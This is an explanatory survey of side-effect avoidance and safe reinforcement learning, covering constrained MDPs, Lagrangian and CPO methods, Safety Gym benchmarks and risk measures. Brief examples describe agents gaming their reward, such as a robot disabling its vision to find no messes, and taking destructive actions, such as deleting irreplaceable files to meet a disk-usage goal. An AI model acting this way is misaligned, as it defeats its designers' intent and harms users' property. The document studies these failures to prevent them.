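# Side-effect avoidance in AI alignment and the safe reinforcement learning tradition

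## The problem both literatures address

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a piece of software, by trial and error. A designer specifies a numerical reward, the agent tries actions, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Nothing in this process protects what the reward leaves out, and an agent working in a house or a computer network can damage many such things.

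Safe reinforcement learning, which descends from operations research and control engineering, mostly adds explicit limits on an agent's behaviour. The designer names a hazard, and the agent has to avoid it or keep it rare. AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, has produced a separate body of work on side effects. A side effect is a change an agent makes to its surroundings that its task does not require and its reward does not reflect. Alignment researchers have mostly tried to penalise an agent for its impact in general, without a list of hazards.

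The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). A designer rewards a robot only for moving a box from one side of a room to the other. A vase of water stands in the direct path. Going around it takes longer and earns no extra reward, so the robot will probably knock the vase over.

### The vase in formal terms

Both literatures describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (where the robot and the box are, whether the vase is whole), a set of actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less.

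A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probabilities with which it picks among several. The value function gives the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy from there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \cdots\right]$$

Here $R_1$ is the reward for the first step, $R_2$ for the second, and so on, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible random outcomes.

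The action-value function, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the same sum for an agent that first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act perfectly by taking the highest-valued action in every state, and many learning algorithms estimate these values.

Suppose the robot earns 1 point for delivering the box, the discount factor is 0.95, the direct route takes five steps and the detour takes seven. The first step's reward counts in full, so a delivery on the fifth step is worth $0.95^4$, or about 0.815, and a delivery on the seventh is worth $0.95^6$, or about 0.735. These are the two Q-values at the start, so the best policy takes the direct route through the vase, for a gain of about 0.08. The vase's price isn't part of the calculation, so the policy would be the same even if the vase were a museum piece. Amodei and colleagues describe this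 problem when they write that a reward covering one aspect of an environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest.

A designer who thinks of the vase beforehand can fix the problem in two obvious ways. The first is a penalty, an amount subtracted from the reward. If breaking the vase on the third step subtracts 0.1, the value of the direct route falls to about 0.724 and the robot takes the detour. The second is a cost, a signal kept separate from the reward (say, 1 whenever a vase breaks), with a limit on its expected total. An MDP with such limits is called a constrained Markov decision process. With a limit of zero, the robot goes around the vase however large the reward for speed. With the penalty, however, the robot goes back to breaking the vase if the designer doubles the reward for delivery and leaves the penalty at 0.1.

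Neither repair protects a vase that nobody thought of. Researchers use the term misspecification for the gap between the reward or cost a designer wrote and what the designer wanted, and in a cluttered room this gap is hard to close by hand. Amodei and colleagues note that the robot might also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and that it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. *Low impact*, a wiki page on the Alignment Forum, adds that a list of forbidden effects becomes less effective as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent can then affect things that were out of its reach when someone wrote the list.

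A more general remedy may be possible. Knocking over furniture is bad in nearly every task a robot might have, so Amodei and colleagues suggest that what an agent learns about side effects in one task could carry over to others. They also expect side effects to be harmful on average, since people have usually arranged their surroundings roughly as they like them. But a general remedy can't simply forbid change. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent making an omelette. A useful safety criterion has to let the agent break eggs while still making it go around the vase.

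### Where the two literatures came from

Researchers studied decision processes with constraints long before there were learning robots. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, considered a system that wears out and an operator who inspects it at intervals and decides whether to maintain or replace it. The operator wants to maximise the expected time between replacements while keeping the probability of replacement through certain undesirable states within fixed bounds. Modern safe reinforcement learning problems have the same form, with one quantity to maximise and others to keep under a limit. Derman gave a chapter of his 1970 textbook to problems with constraints, and Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, treats that chapter as the starting point for the subject. Reinforcement learning researchers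 tend to credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book instead.

Work on risk began at about the same time. An ordinary MDP ranks policies by their average reward, but a policy with an excellent average can still occasionally fail terribly. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Howard and Matheson, 1972) replaced the average with a certain equivalent, the guaranteed amount that a decision-maker with a given attitude to risk would accept in place of the uncertain reward.

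By the 1990s researchers were applying these ideas to agents that learn, and a 2015 survey gave this work a common name. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2015) defined the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to ensure reasonable performance, respect safety constraints, or both, "during the learning and/or deployment processes". They divided the methods into those that change what the agent optimises and those that change how it explores. Their motivating cases were practical, such as expensive robots and model helicopters that crash. Seven years later, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that safe control had a long history but the study of safe reinforcement learning algorithms was still in its early stages. Constraints have since come to dominate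 the field, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the constrained MDP as its prevalent formalism.

The work on impact has a shorter history, with one early forerunner. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes an imaginary software agent that is told to bring disk use below 90% and does so by deleting irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up. Weld and Etzioni's remedy used classical planning, in which a program searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. It let users state conditions that the agent must never disturb and others that it should restore when it has finished, but users had to write these conditions themselves.

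The idea of penalising impact in general came from people worried about far more powerful systems. In a LessWrong post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong (2012) asked readers for help in measuring how much the world with a given AI would differ from a world in which a chance event had prevented its creation. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) developed the proposal in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. The paper begins with a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and whose designer tries to make that goal safe by adding prohibitions. The designer forbids killing, then has to forbid imprisonment, then the loss of happiness or free will, and the list grows with the machine's power. A penalty on all large changes would, if it worked, make these prohibitions unnecessary.

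*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* moved the idea from superintelligence to ordinary machine learning in 2016. It cited Armstrong's post as an informal treatment of the problem and proposed experiments in toy environments full of vases. Formal impact measures, tested in small simulated worlds, followed between 2018 and 2020. Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind penalised an agent for losing the ability to reach states it could otherwise have reached. In 2019, Turner and colleagues generalised this to the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals.

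The two literatures' different starting points explain much of their difference in method. An engineer with one helicopter knows fairly well what a crash is and can specify it, but someone planning for a machine more capable than its designers has much less reason to trust any list of outcomes to avoid.

### How *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorted the failures

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended, harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They described five research problems, grouped them by where the design goes wrong, and used an office-cleaning robot as the running example.

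| Where the design goes wrong | Problem | The cleaning robot |
|---|---|---|
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way |
| The designer wrote the wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| The designer can judge behaviour correctly, but cannot afford to do so often | Scalable oversight | Has to treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper with few chances to ask the owner |
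| The objective is right, but the agent learns from too little data or with too weak a model | Safe exploration | Puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet to see what happens |
| The objective is right, but the agent learns from too little data or with too weak a model | Distributional shift | Uses factory-floor methods in an office |

Side effects come from a wrong objective, which leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. If the box-carrying robot knew everything about the room, it would still go through the vase, and would do so more reliably. Unsafe exploration can happen even when the objective is right. Suppose the designer has put the 0.1-point penalty into the reward, so that the best policy is the detour, and switches on an untrained robot. The robot has no estimate yet of the penalty for breaking a vase. If it explores with epsilon-greedy, a common rule that picks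 a random action a fixed share of the time without avoiding dangerous ones, it may break several vases before it learns to avoid them. Someone who finds a broken vase cannot tell which failure caused it, but the two need different fixes: a better reward for the wrong objective, and more cautious learning for the unsafe exploration.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues found a sizable body of earlier work on problems that arise during learning, but much less on wrong objectives. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems they discussed and referred readers to García and Fernández for a full review. They described their own suggestions on wrong objectives as preliminary. One possible explanation they considered for the shortage of earlier work is that side effects are much more likely in complex environments, which earlier agents rarely dealt with.

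This seems right as a description of impact penalties, since little existed at the time beyond Armstrong's proposals. But safe exploration is only part of safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández's definition of the field covers deployment as well as learning, and one of their two families of methods changes the objective itself. A limit on broken vases, for example, still applies to the robot after training, and adding one corrects the objective in that respect. Krakovna and colleagues later remarked that machine learning had studied side effects mostly in the context of safe exploration, so some of the relevant earlier work falls under safe exploration in the 2016 division.

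Both literatures also face the difficulty of listing every hazard in advance. Engineers can program a learning helicopter to override its own policy and climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues grant that such rules work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them, but doubt that anyone could write enough rules for an agent that runs a power grid. They make the same argument about side effects such as broken vases, but here the agent's objective is correct.

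### The questions that divide them

The largest disagreement is over who decides what counts as harm. In a constrained MDP, the designer decides by writing the cost function and setting the limit. Kushwaha and colleagues call reward specification and alignment complementary to safe reinforcement learning, which in effect makes checking what the designer wrote a related but separate problem. Impact penalties were supposed to spare the designer most of that work, but even their inventors are unsure how much they can. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Krakovna thought it probably impossible for an impact measure to be both useful and independent of human values. The agent could also learn which effects matter from people or from other tasks.

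The two literatures also disagree about whether to use penalties or constraints. Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty because they found constraints too inflexible for a general criterion. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would forbid making an omelette, whatever the reward, because the eggs can't be unbroken. But a standard way to solve a constrained problem is to turn each constraint into a weighted penalty, so the two camps may disagree only about who sets the weight and when, not about the mathematics.

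Both literatures use reversibility, the ability to return to an earlier state, as a proxy for safety that doesn't require a list of hazards. This rightly discourages an agent from breaking a vase, but it also discourages it from breaking eggs to make an omelette. It is also unclear how far an agent can rely on reversibility in a world that changes irreversibly even when the agent does nothing. The two literatures differ in when the harm they focus on occurs. Much of safe reinforcement learning tries to limit damage while the agent is still learning, whereas the main worry about a misspecified reward is what the agent does once it has learned.

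## Safety as a constraint the designer states

Constrained reinforcement learning starts with hazards that a designer can name. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, follow Altman's 1999 book in defining the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). They add to an ordinary MDP a set of cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$, each of which assigns a number to every transition just as the reward does, and a limit $d_i$ for each cost. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total discounted reward of a policy and $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ its expected total for cost $i$, the problem is

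$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m$$

A policy is feasible if it stays within every limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest reward. When there are few states and the designer knows the transition probabilities, linear programming finds the solution exactly. Robots with neural-network policies and no known model need other methods.

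The limits apply to average costs. Suppose the box-carrying robot incurs a cost of 1 when the vase breaks. On the direct route this happens at the third step, so with a discount factor of 0.95 the route has an expected cost of $0.95^2$, or about 0.90. With a limit of 0.45, the best policy picks a route at random at the start of each delivery and breaks the vase about half the time. A designer who wants no broken vases has to set the limit to zero.

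### Why the hazards should stay out of the reward

The alternative is a penalty, which subtracts the same cost, multiplied by some weight, from the reward. In the vase room, the robot always breaks the vase if the weight is below about 0.088 and never does if it is above. This threshold isn't a safety level, because it depends on the lengths of the two routes, the discount factor and the reward for delivery. The designer can calculate it here because the room has only two routes. In a realistic task, the designer has to train the agent to find out what a given weight does.

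In *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) argue that constraints should be the standard way to specify safety, mainly because no one can work out before running the algorithm how heavily to weight a penalty for unsafe behaviour to reach a desired level of safety. If the weight is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. They add that a fixed weight doesn't account for harm during training, even if it eventually leads to a safe policy.

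Experiments support the first point. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower zone. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated this limit heavily, and with a weight of 5 it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. A weight that works in one task also does not carry over to the next. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a search for the largest fixed weight at which agents keep more than 75% of their unpenalised return. That weight was 30 when a simple point robot had to reach a series of goals, 10 when a wheeled car had the same task, and 1 in a small navigation task called DarkRoom.

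Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same argument for deep learning in general. In one example, a classifier has to assign an average probability of at least 70% to a certain class. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a constrained method, 15 reached the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a weight that worked, but each attempt is a full training run. They also argue that constraints improve accountability, which seems important for safety. Anyone can check a model against a stated limit, and relaxing the limit visibly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

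Constraints also fit the practice of safety engineers, who reduce harm by keeping a system away from the circumstances that lead to it. Ray and colleagues observe that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which reducing cost further does not make the system meaningfully safer. The limit $d$ marks this point, whereas a penalty keeps rewarding the agent for reducing cost beyond it. Costs kept separate from the reward may also transfer better between tasks. A reward for assembling one product is little help in teaching a robot to assemble another, but a cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building. Ray and colleagues also address the objection that constraints merely move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too.

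This argument is strongest for non-negotiable requirements. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may be the better choice for a soft preference, or for a proxy with no clear threshold. A designer can say how many collisions are acceptable, but it is much less clear how to put a number on how much a household robot may change a house.

### The Lagrangian method

A constrained problem still needs an algorithm, and the most common one treats the penalty weight as something to learn. For a single cost, the Lagrangian is

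$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda \left( J_C(\pi) - d \right), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm looks for the policy that makes $L$ as large as possible and the multiplier that makes it as small as possible. When the cost is over the limit, the term in brackets is positive and a larger $\lambda$ reduces $L$, so the multiplier rises. When the cost is under the limit, it falls. In practice the algorithm repeats four steps:

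1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and record rewards and costs.
2. Estimate the average total cost per episode.
3. Adjust the policy slightly to increase reward minus $\lambda$ times cost.
4. Raise or lower $\lambda$ according to how far the measured cost was from the limit.

The fourth step uses the following rule, given here as in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a widely used software library:

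$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\left( \lambda_k + \eta \left( J_C(\pi_k) - d \right), \; 0 \right)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the multiplier changes. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, the multiplier is 0.5 and the step size is 0.01. If the current policy averages 40 unsafe steps, the new multiplier is $0.5 + 0.01 \times (40 - 25) = 0.65$, so each unsafe step now reduces the agent's reward by 0.65 instead of 0.5. If the next batch averages 20, the multiplier falls to 0.60. The multiplier stops changing when the average number of unsafe steps settles at the limit, or when the multiplier reaches zero because the agent has no reason to exceed the limit even without a penalty.

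Researchers usually combine this rule with a standard learning algorithm, either proximal policy optimization (PPO) or trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which both keep each change to the policy small. The resulting algorithms are called PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian.

The method's weakness is that the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. In one of the 2017 experiments, the four-legged robot roughly kept to its limit for about 350 rounds of training, then learned to run and went far over the limit before the multiplier had risen enough to correct it. Starting with a very high multiplier of 1,000 kept a simpler robot within its limit but could greatly reduce its reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against mistaking the method for a hard safety filter, since a policy may violate the constraint while the multiplier is still adapting.

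The designer must still choose the starting multiplier and the step size, and OmniSafe describes the method as sensitive to both. Ramirez and colleagues argue that this differs from tuning a penalty weight, because a badly chosen step size means solving the right problem poorly, whereas a badly chosen weight changes the problem being solved. That seems fair, although the distinction helps little during a training run on real hardware. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reduces the delay with a standard tool from control engineering, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation and how fast the cost is changing, as well as to accumulated violations.

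### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to satisfy the constraints, at least approximately. Their algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over from the last, and sets it so that the next policy should meet the limit.

The difficulty is that nobody knows a new policy's cost until the agent has tried it. CPO predicts the cost from data that the agent collected with the current policy $\pi_k$. The prediction uses the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is the extra total cost to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of acting as the current policy normally would. The reward advantage $A^{\pi_k}(s,a)$ is defined in the same way. Each update solves

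$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ A^{\pi_k}(s,a) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \, \mathbb{E}\left[ A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a) \right] \le d, \qquad \bar{D}_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The averages are taken over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy would take there. The last condition keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the predictions are reliable only for similar policies. $\bar{D}_{KL}$ measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, and the trust region is the set of policies within $\delta$ of the current one.

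Even this problem is too hard to solve directly when the policy is a neural network, so CPO replaces the reward and cost with straight-line approximations, solves the simpler problem, and then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the limit. In the earlier example, with a measured cost of 40 and a limit of 25, the Lagrangian method would raise its multiplier a little and continue training. CPO would look for a nearby policy with a predicted cost of 25 or less. If there were none, it would ignore the reward for that update and reduce the cost as much as the trust region allowed.

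CPO comes with a guarantee. If each update solves the problem above exactly, the cost of the new policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state, ignoring its sign. This is weaker than it looks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound excludes nothing once $\epsilon$ exceeds about 0.07. The case for CPO therefore rests mostly on experiments.

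In 2017, Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on three simulated robots: a point, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. All three had to run in circles within a safe zone, and the point and the ant also had to collect apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every case, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected. In most of these tests, the constrained cost included an extra penalty for states that a learned model predicted would lead to unsafe ones, which gave the algorithms a margin of safety.

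### What the limit can apply to

Both algorithms control an expected total, which is only one way to state a safety requirement. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven. The main differences are between three kinds, shown here without discounting:

| What the designer limits | Condition | For a robot among vases |
|---|---|---|
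| Expected total cost | $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$ | It breaks at most $d$ vases per episode on average |
| Probability of a violation | $P(\text{any unsafe state}) \le \xi$ | It breaks anything at all in at most a share $\xi$ of episodes |
| Cost at every step | $P(c_t \le \xi) = 1$ for every $t$ | With $\xi = 0$, it never breaks a vase |

The choice of condition can change which of two policies counts as safer. Suppose that in 100 episodes one robot breaks a single vase in each of ten episodes, while another breaks ten vases in one episode and none in the rest. Both average 0.1 vases per episode, so they are equally safe under the first condition. The chance of breaking anything is 10% for the first robot and 1% for the second, so the second robot is safer under the second condition. A designer who wants to prevent rare but severe damage can instead limit the average number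 of vases broken in the worst few per cent of episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk. Neither robot meets the third condition if the threshold is zero.

Because the conditions are related, researchers can replace a harder one with an easier one. The probability of breaking anything can't exceed the expected number of broken vases, so limiting the expected number to 0.01 guarantees at most a 1% chance of any breakage. This limit is cautious, since it would also reject the second robot, whose chance of breakage is exactly 1%. Similarly, an absolute cap on total cost can become a limit at every step if the agent tracks how much of the cap remains and never exceeds that amount.

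Wachi and colleagues point out that stricter conditions usually mean lower reward. They also distinguish methods that guarantee safety only after learning has converged from those that guarantee it during training too. Algorithms that limit the expected total cost mostly belong to the first group, while those with a guarantee during training typically limit the cost at every step. Most algorithms in well-known software libraries limit a total, so a designer who uses one will probably get a guarantee that holds on average and only for the finished policy.

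### Safety Gym

By 2019 researchers were testing constrained algorithms on different tasks and in different ways, which made the results hard to compare. Ray and colleagues, then at OpenAI, built Safety Gym as a common benchmark. It has three simulated robots (a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") and three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box). Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with hazards, which makes 18 constrained environments. Each also has a version without hazards for debugging. The hazards include forbidden areas on the floor, fragile vases, pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent can't memorise a safe path.

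The environment returns a cost of 1, separate from the reward, for each step with an unsafe interaction. The cost covers only the interactions the designer chose to count as unsafe. The easier goal-reaching environments contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, so an algorithm could get a perfect safety score there even if the robot knocks the vase over.

The benchmark has three measures:

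- the average return of the final policy
- how far the final policy's cost exceeds the limit, counted as zero if it doesn't
- the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over the whole of training and so counts the harm done while learning

Ray and colleagues set the limit at 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. They divided each result by that of ordinary PPO, which ignores costs, and averaged over all 18 environments with three training runs in each. The 2019 results were:

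| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (unconstrained) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The two Lagrangian methods nearly eliminated the violations but achieved only a quarter to a third of PPO's return. CPO kept most of the return but still had 59% of PPO's excess cost, which contradicts the 2017 results. Ray and colleagues, who include CPO's first author, attributed this to approximation errors and concluded that the new environments were harder than CPO's earlier test environments. They had also left out the learned predictor of trouble. They tuned all the algorithms by hand and cautioned that the results might not reflect any algorithm's best performance.

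Some loss of return is unavoidable, because PPO earns part of its return by driving through hazards, and nobody knows how much a perfect constrained agent would earn. But the losses grew sharply with difficulty. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's return in the easier environments and 15% in the harder ones. With the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially nothing, although unconstrained PPO had learned to walk. Agents also did considerable harm on the way to a safe policy, as the cost rates of about a quarter show. Ray and colleagues saw this as a basic limit of standard methods that learn without a model of the environment or a memory of past experience, since their agents must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn from them.

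### What has changed since 2019

Other researchers now maintain an extended version of the benchmark, called Safety Gymnasium. In some of its newer tasks, a robot must run while staying below a speed limit. Other benchmarks fall outside robotics, such as *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), which tests CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and other algorithms on practical problems from operations research.

CPO looks better in recent tests than it did in 2019, though still not reliable. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared twelve algorithms on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with the same limit of 25. In the four navigation tasks, three of the algorithms had these returns, with the average cost in brackets:

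| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.78 (22.0) | 22.58 (26.9) | 23.79 (23.7) |
| CarGoal | 27.70 (26.8) | 26.67 (27.4) | 27.11 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.05 (24.1) | 7.02 (25.0) | 10.15 (24.4) |
| CarButton | 0.52 (25.8) | 0.85 (33.3) | 0.70 (23.4) |

CPO is now within a few points of the limit in three of the four tasks, and its returns are similar to PPO-Lagrangian's. The tasks, software and measures differ from those of 2019, so this isn't a clean measure of progress. CSPO, the new algorithm, is a Lagrangian method that adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is stronger when the cost responds less to changes in the policy, so the agent can get back under the limit before the multiplier has fully adjusted. CSPO kept its average cost under the limit in all nine tasks.

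Much other recent work tries to stop the multiplier from lagging and oscillating. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control system with unknown disturbances and derives an update rule that includes the classic and PID rules as special cases. The rule has so far been tested only in simulation. The problem isn't solved, since in *SteinGate*'s (2026) experiments PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian stayed above the cost limit for long periods, and CPO's costs were near or above it. The 2019 finding that Lagrangian methods more or less reliably enforce constraints therefore seems to depend on the tasks and the tuning.

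Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, make a more basic criticism of the limit of 25. They argue that no positive number of violations is acceptable where a violation means catastrophe, and that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a setting of the algorithm. They set the limit to zero and measured the share of episodes without a violation. A zero limit is awkward for the Lagrangian method because costs are never negative, so the multiplier can only rise. If it starts too low, the agent may behave unsafely for a long time, and if it rises too high, the algorithm can't lower it.

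In the harder version of the goal-reaching task with the point robot, PPO-Lagrangian avoided violations in 47% of episodes. CPO avoided them in 86%, but its average return was negative, so it stayed safe largely by failing at the task. SB-TRPO, the algorithm proposed by Wagner and colleagues, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest possible reduction in cost, which leaves room to improve the reward. It earned a positive return but avoided violations in only 68% of episodes. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and Wagner and colleagues recommend additional safeguards at deployment even for SB-TRPO.

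## Risk measures and harm during learning

Constraints are only one branch of safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández divide the field's methods into two groups. The first changes what the agent optimises, and includes constraints, worst-case criteria and criteria that weigh reward against risk. The second changes how the agent explores, either by giving it outside knowledge, such as a teacher's advice, or by steering it away from actions that look risky. García and Fernández acknowledge that the groups overlap, because an agent with a different objective also explores differently.

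### Measuring risk

Suppose one policy always incurs a penalty of 1, while another incurs a penalty of 10 with a probability of 10% and otherwise none. Both have an average penalty of 1, so an ordinary reinforcement learning agent is indifferent between them. A risk-sensitive agent prefers the certain penalty, and how strongly depends on how its designer measures risk.

The simplest measure is the worst case. If $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of all histories that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the total discounted reward in history $w$, the agent solves

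$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

This agent compares a certain loss of 1 with a possible loss of 10 and takes the certain loss. It would make the same choice even if the chance of losing 10 were one in a million, which is the main objection to the criterion. García and Fernández report that an agent of this kind was so extremely pessimistic in a simulated world with cliffs that the method could do more harm than good. A related version guards against errors in the agent's model of the world. It averages over chance under each candidate set of transition probabilities, then takes the lowest average.

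Another option is to limit the variance of the total reward, or to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. The gamble has a variance of $0.1 \times 10^2 - 1^2 = 9$ and the certain cost has none, so a limit of 5 excludes the gamble. But the same limit allows a policy that always incurs a cost of 100, because its variance is also zero. Variance also counts unusually good outcomes as risk, and it can understate rare but severe losses.

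Exponential utility, which *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* brought into the field in 1972, gives large losses extra weight. Its certain equivalent is

$$\rho_\beta(R) = -\frac{1}{\beta} \ln \mathbb{E}\left[ e^{-\beta R} \right]$$

where $R$ is the total discounted reward and a positive $\beta$ makes the agent risk-averse. The exponential grows so fast that the largest losses dominate the average, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. For small $\beta$ the formula is close to $\mathbb{E}[R] - \frac{\beta}{2} \mathrm{Var}(R)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gamble is as bad as a certain cost of 1.59, and with $\beta = 1$ it is as bad as a certain cost of 7.70. As $\beta$ grows further this figure approaches 10, the worst case. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, describe exponential utility as the most widely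 used measure in risk-sensitive dynamic decisions, mainly because the mathematics stays manageable.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes, has this formula for a random cost $C$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha} \, \mathbb{E}\left[ \max(C - \eta, 0) \right] \right\}$$

The second term adds the average excess over the threshold $\eta$, multiplied by $1/\alpha$. Over the worst tenth of outcomes, the certain cost averages 1 and the gamble averages 10. Over the worst fifth, the gamble averages 5, because half of those outcomes have zero cost. With $\alpha = 1$, CVaR is the ordinary average.

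Value at risk, an older measure from finance, is the smallest threshold that the cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$. It can be badly misleading. The gamble costs more than zero only 10% of the time, so its 10% value at risk is zero. It therefore looks safer than the certain cost, and would still look safer if the possible loss were 1,000.

| Measure | Certain cost of 1 | 10% chance of a cost of 10 |
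|---|---|---|
| Average | 1 | 1 |
| Variance | 0 | 9 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.1$ (equivalent certain cost) | 1 | 1.59 |
| Exponential utility, $\beta = 1$ (equivalent certain cost) | 1 | 7.70 |
| Value at risk, worst 10% | 1 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 10 |

In a task with many steps, the designer also has to decide where to apply the risk measure. If the designer applies it to the total reward, the best action can depend on how much the agent has already gained or lost, so algorithms typically have to add a running total to the state. The designer can instead apply the measure recursively, adjusting for risk at every step. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show that, under suitable conditions, the agent can then use the same rule for choosing actions at every step.

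Exponential utility was long easier to analyse than to use in learning algorithms. In 2015, García and Fernández listed two obstacles: the best policy could change over time, and few learning algorithms worked without a model of the environment. In *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026) developed the first Q-learning-style algorithms for discounted problems with this objective and proved that they converge. Q-learning is a standard model-free method that learns the values of actions.

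In an example from Thoppe and colleagues, risk aversion reverses an agent's decision. The agent can wait for no reward, or take an action that earns 1 point but has a 1% chance of trapping it forever in a state where it loses 10 points per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the trap is worth −100. An ordinary agent values the risky action at 0.917 and waiting at 0.826, so it takes the risk. Under their method, with a risk parameter of 0.1, the risky action is worth −47.59 and waiting is worth 0, so the agent waits. Other researchers are extending risk-sensitive methods to agents that learn only from recorded data, as in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) and *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (2025).

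### Why risk aversion does not protect the vase

All these measures are computed from the possible values of the reward, or of a cost that the designer has written down. In the box-carrying example, the direct route through the vase is worth 0.815 and the detour 0.735. Neither route involves chance, so exponential utility, CVaR and the worst case leave both values unchanged, and the robot goes through the vase however risk-averse the designer makes it.

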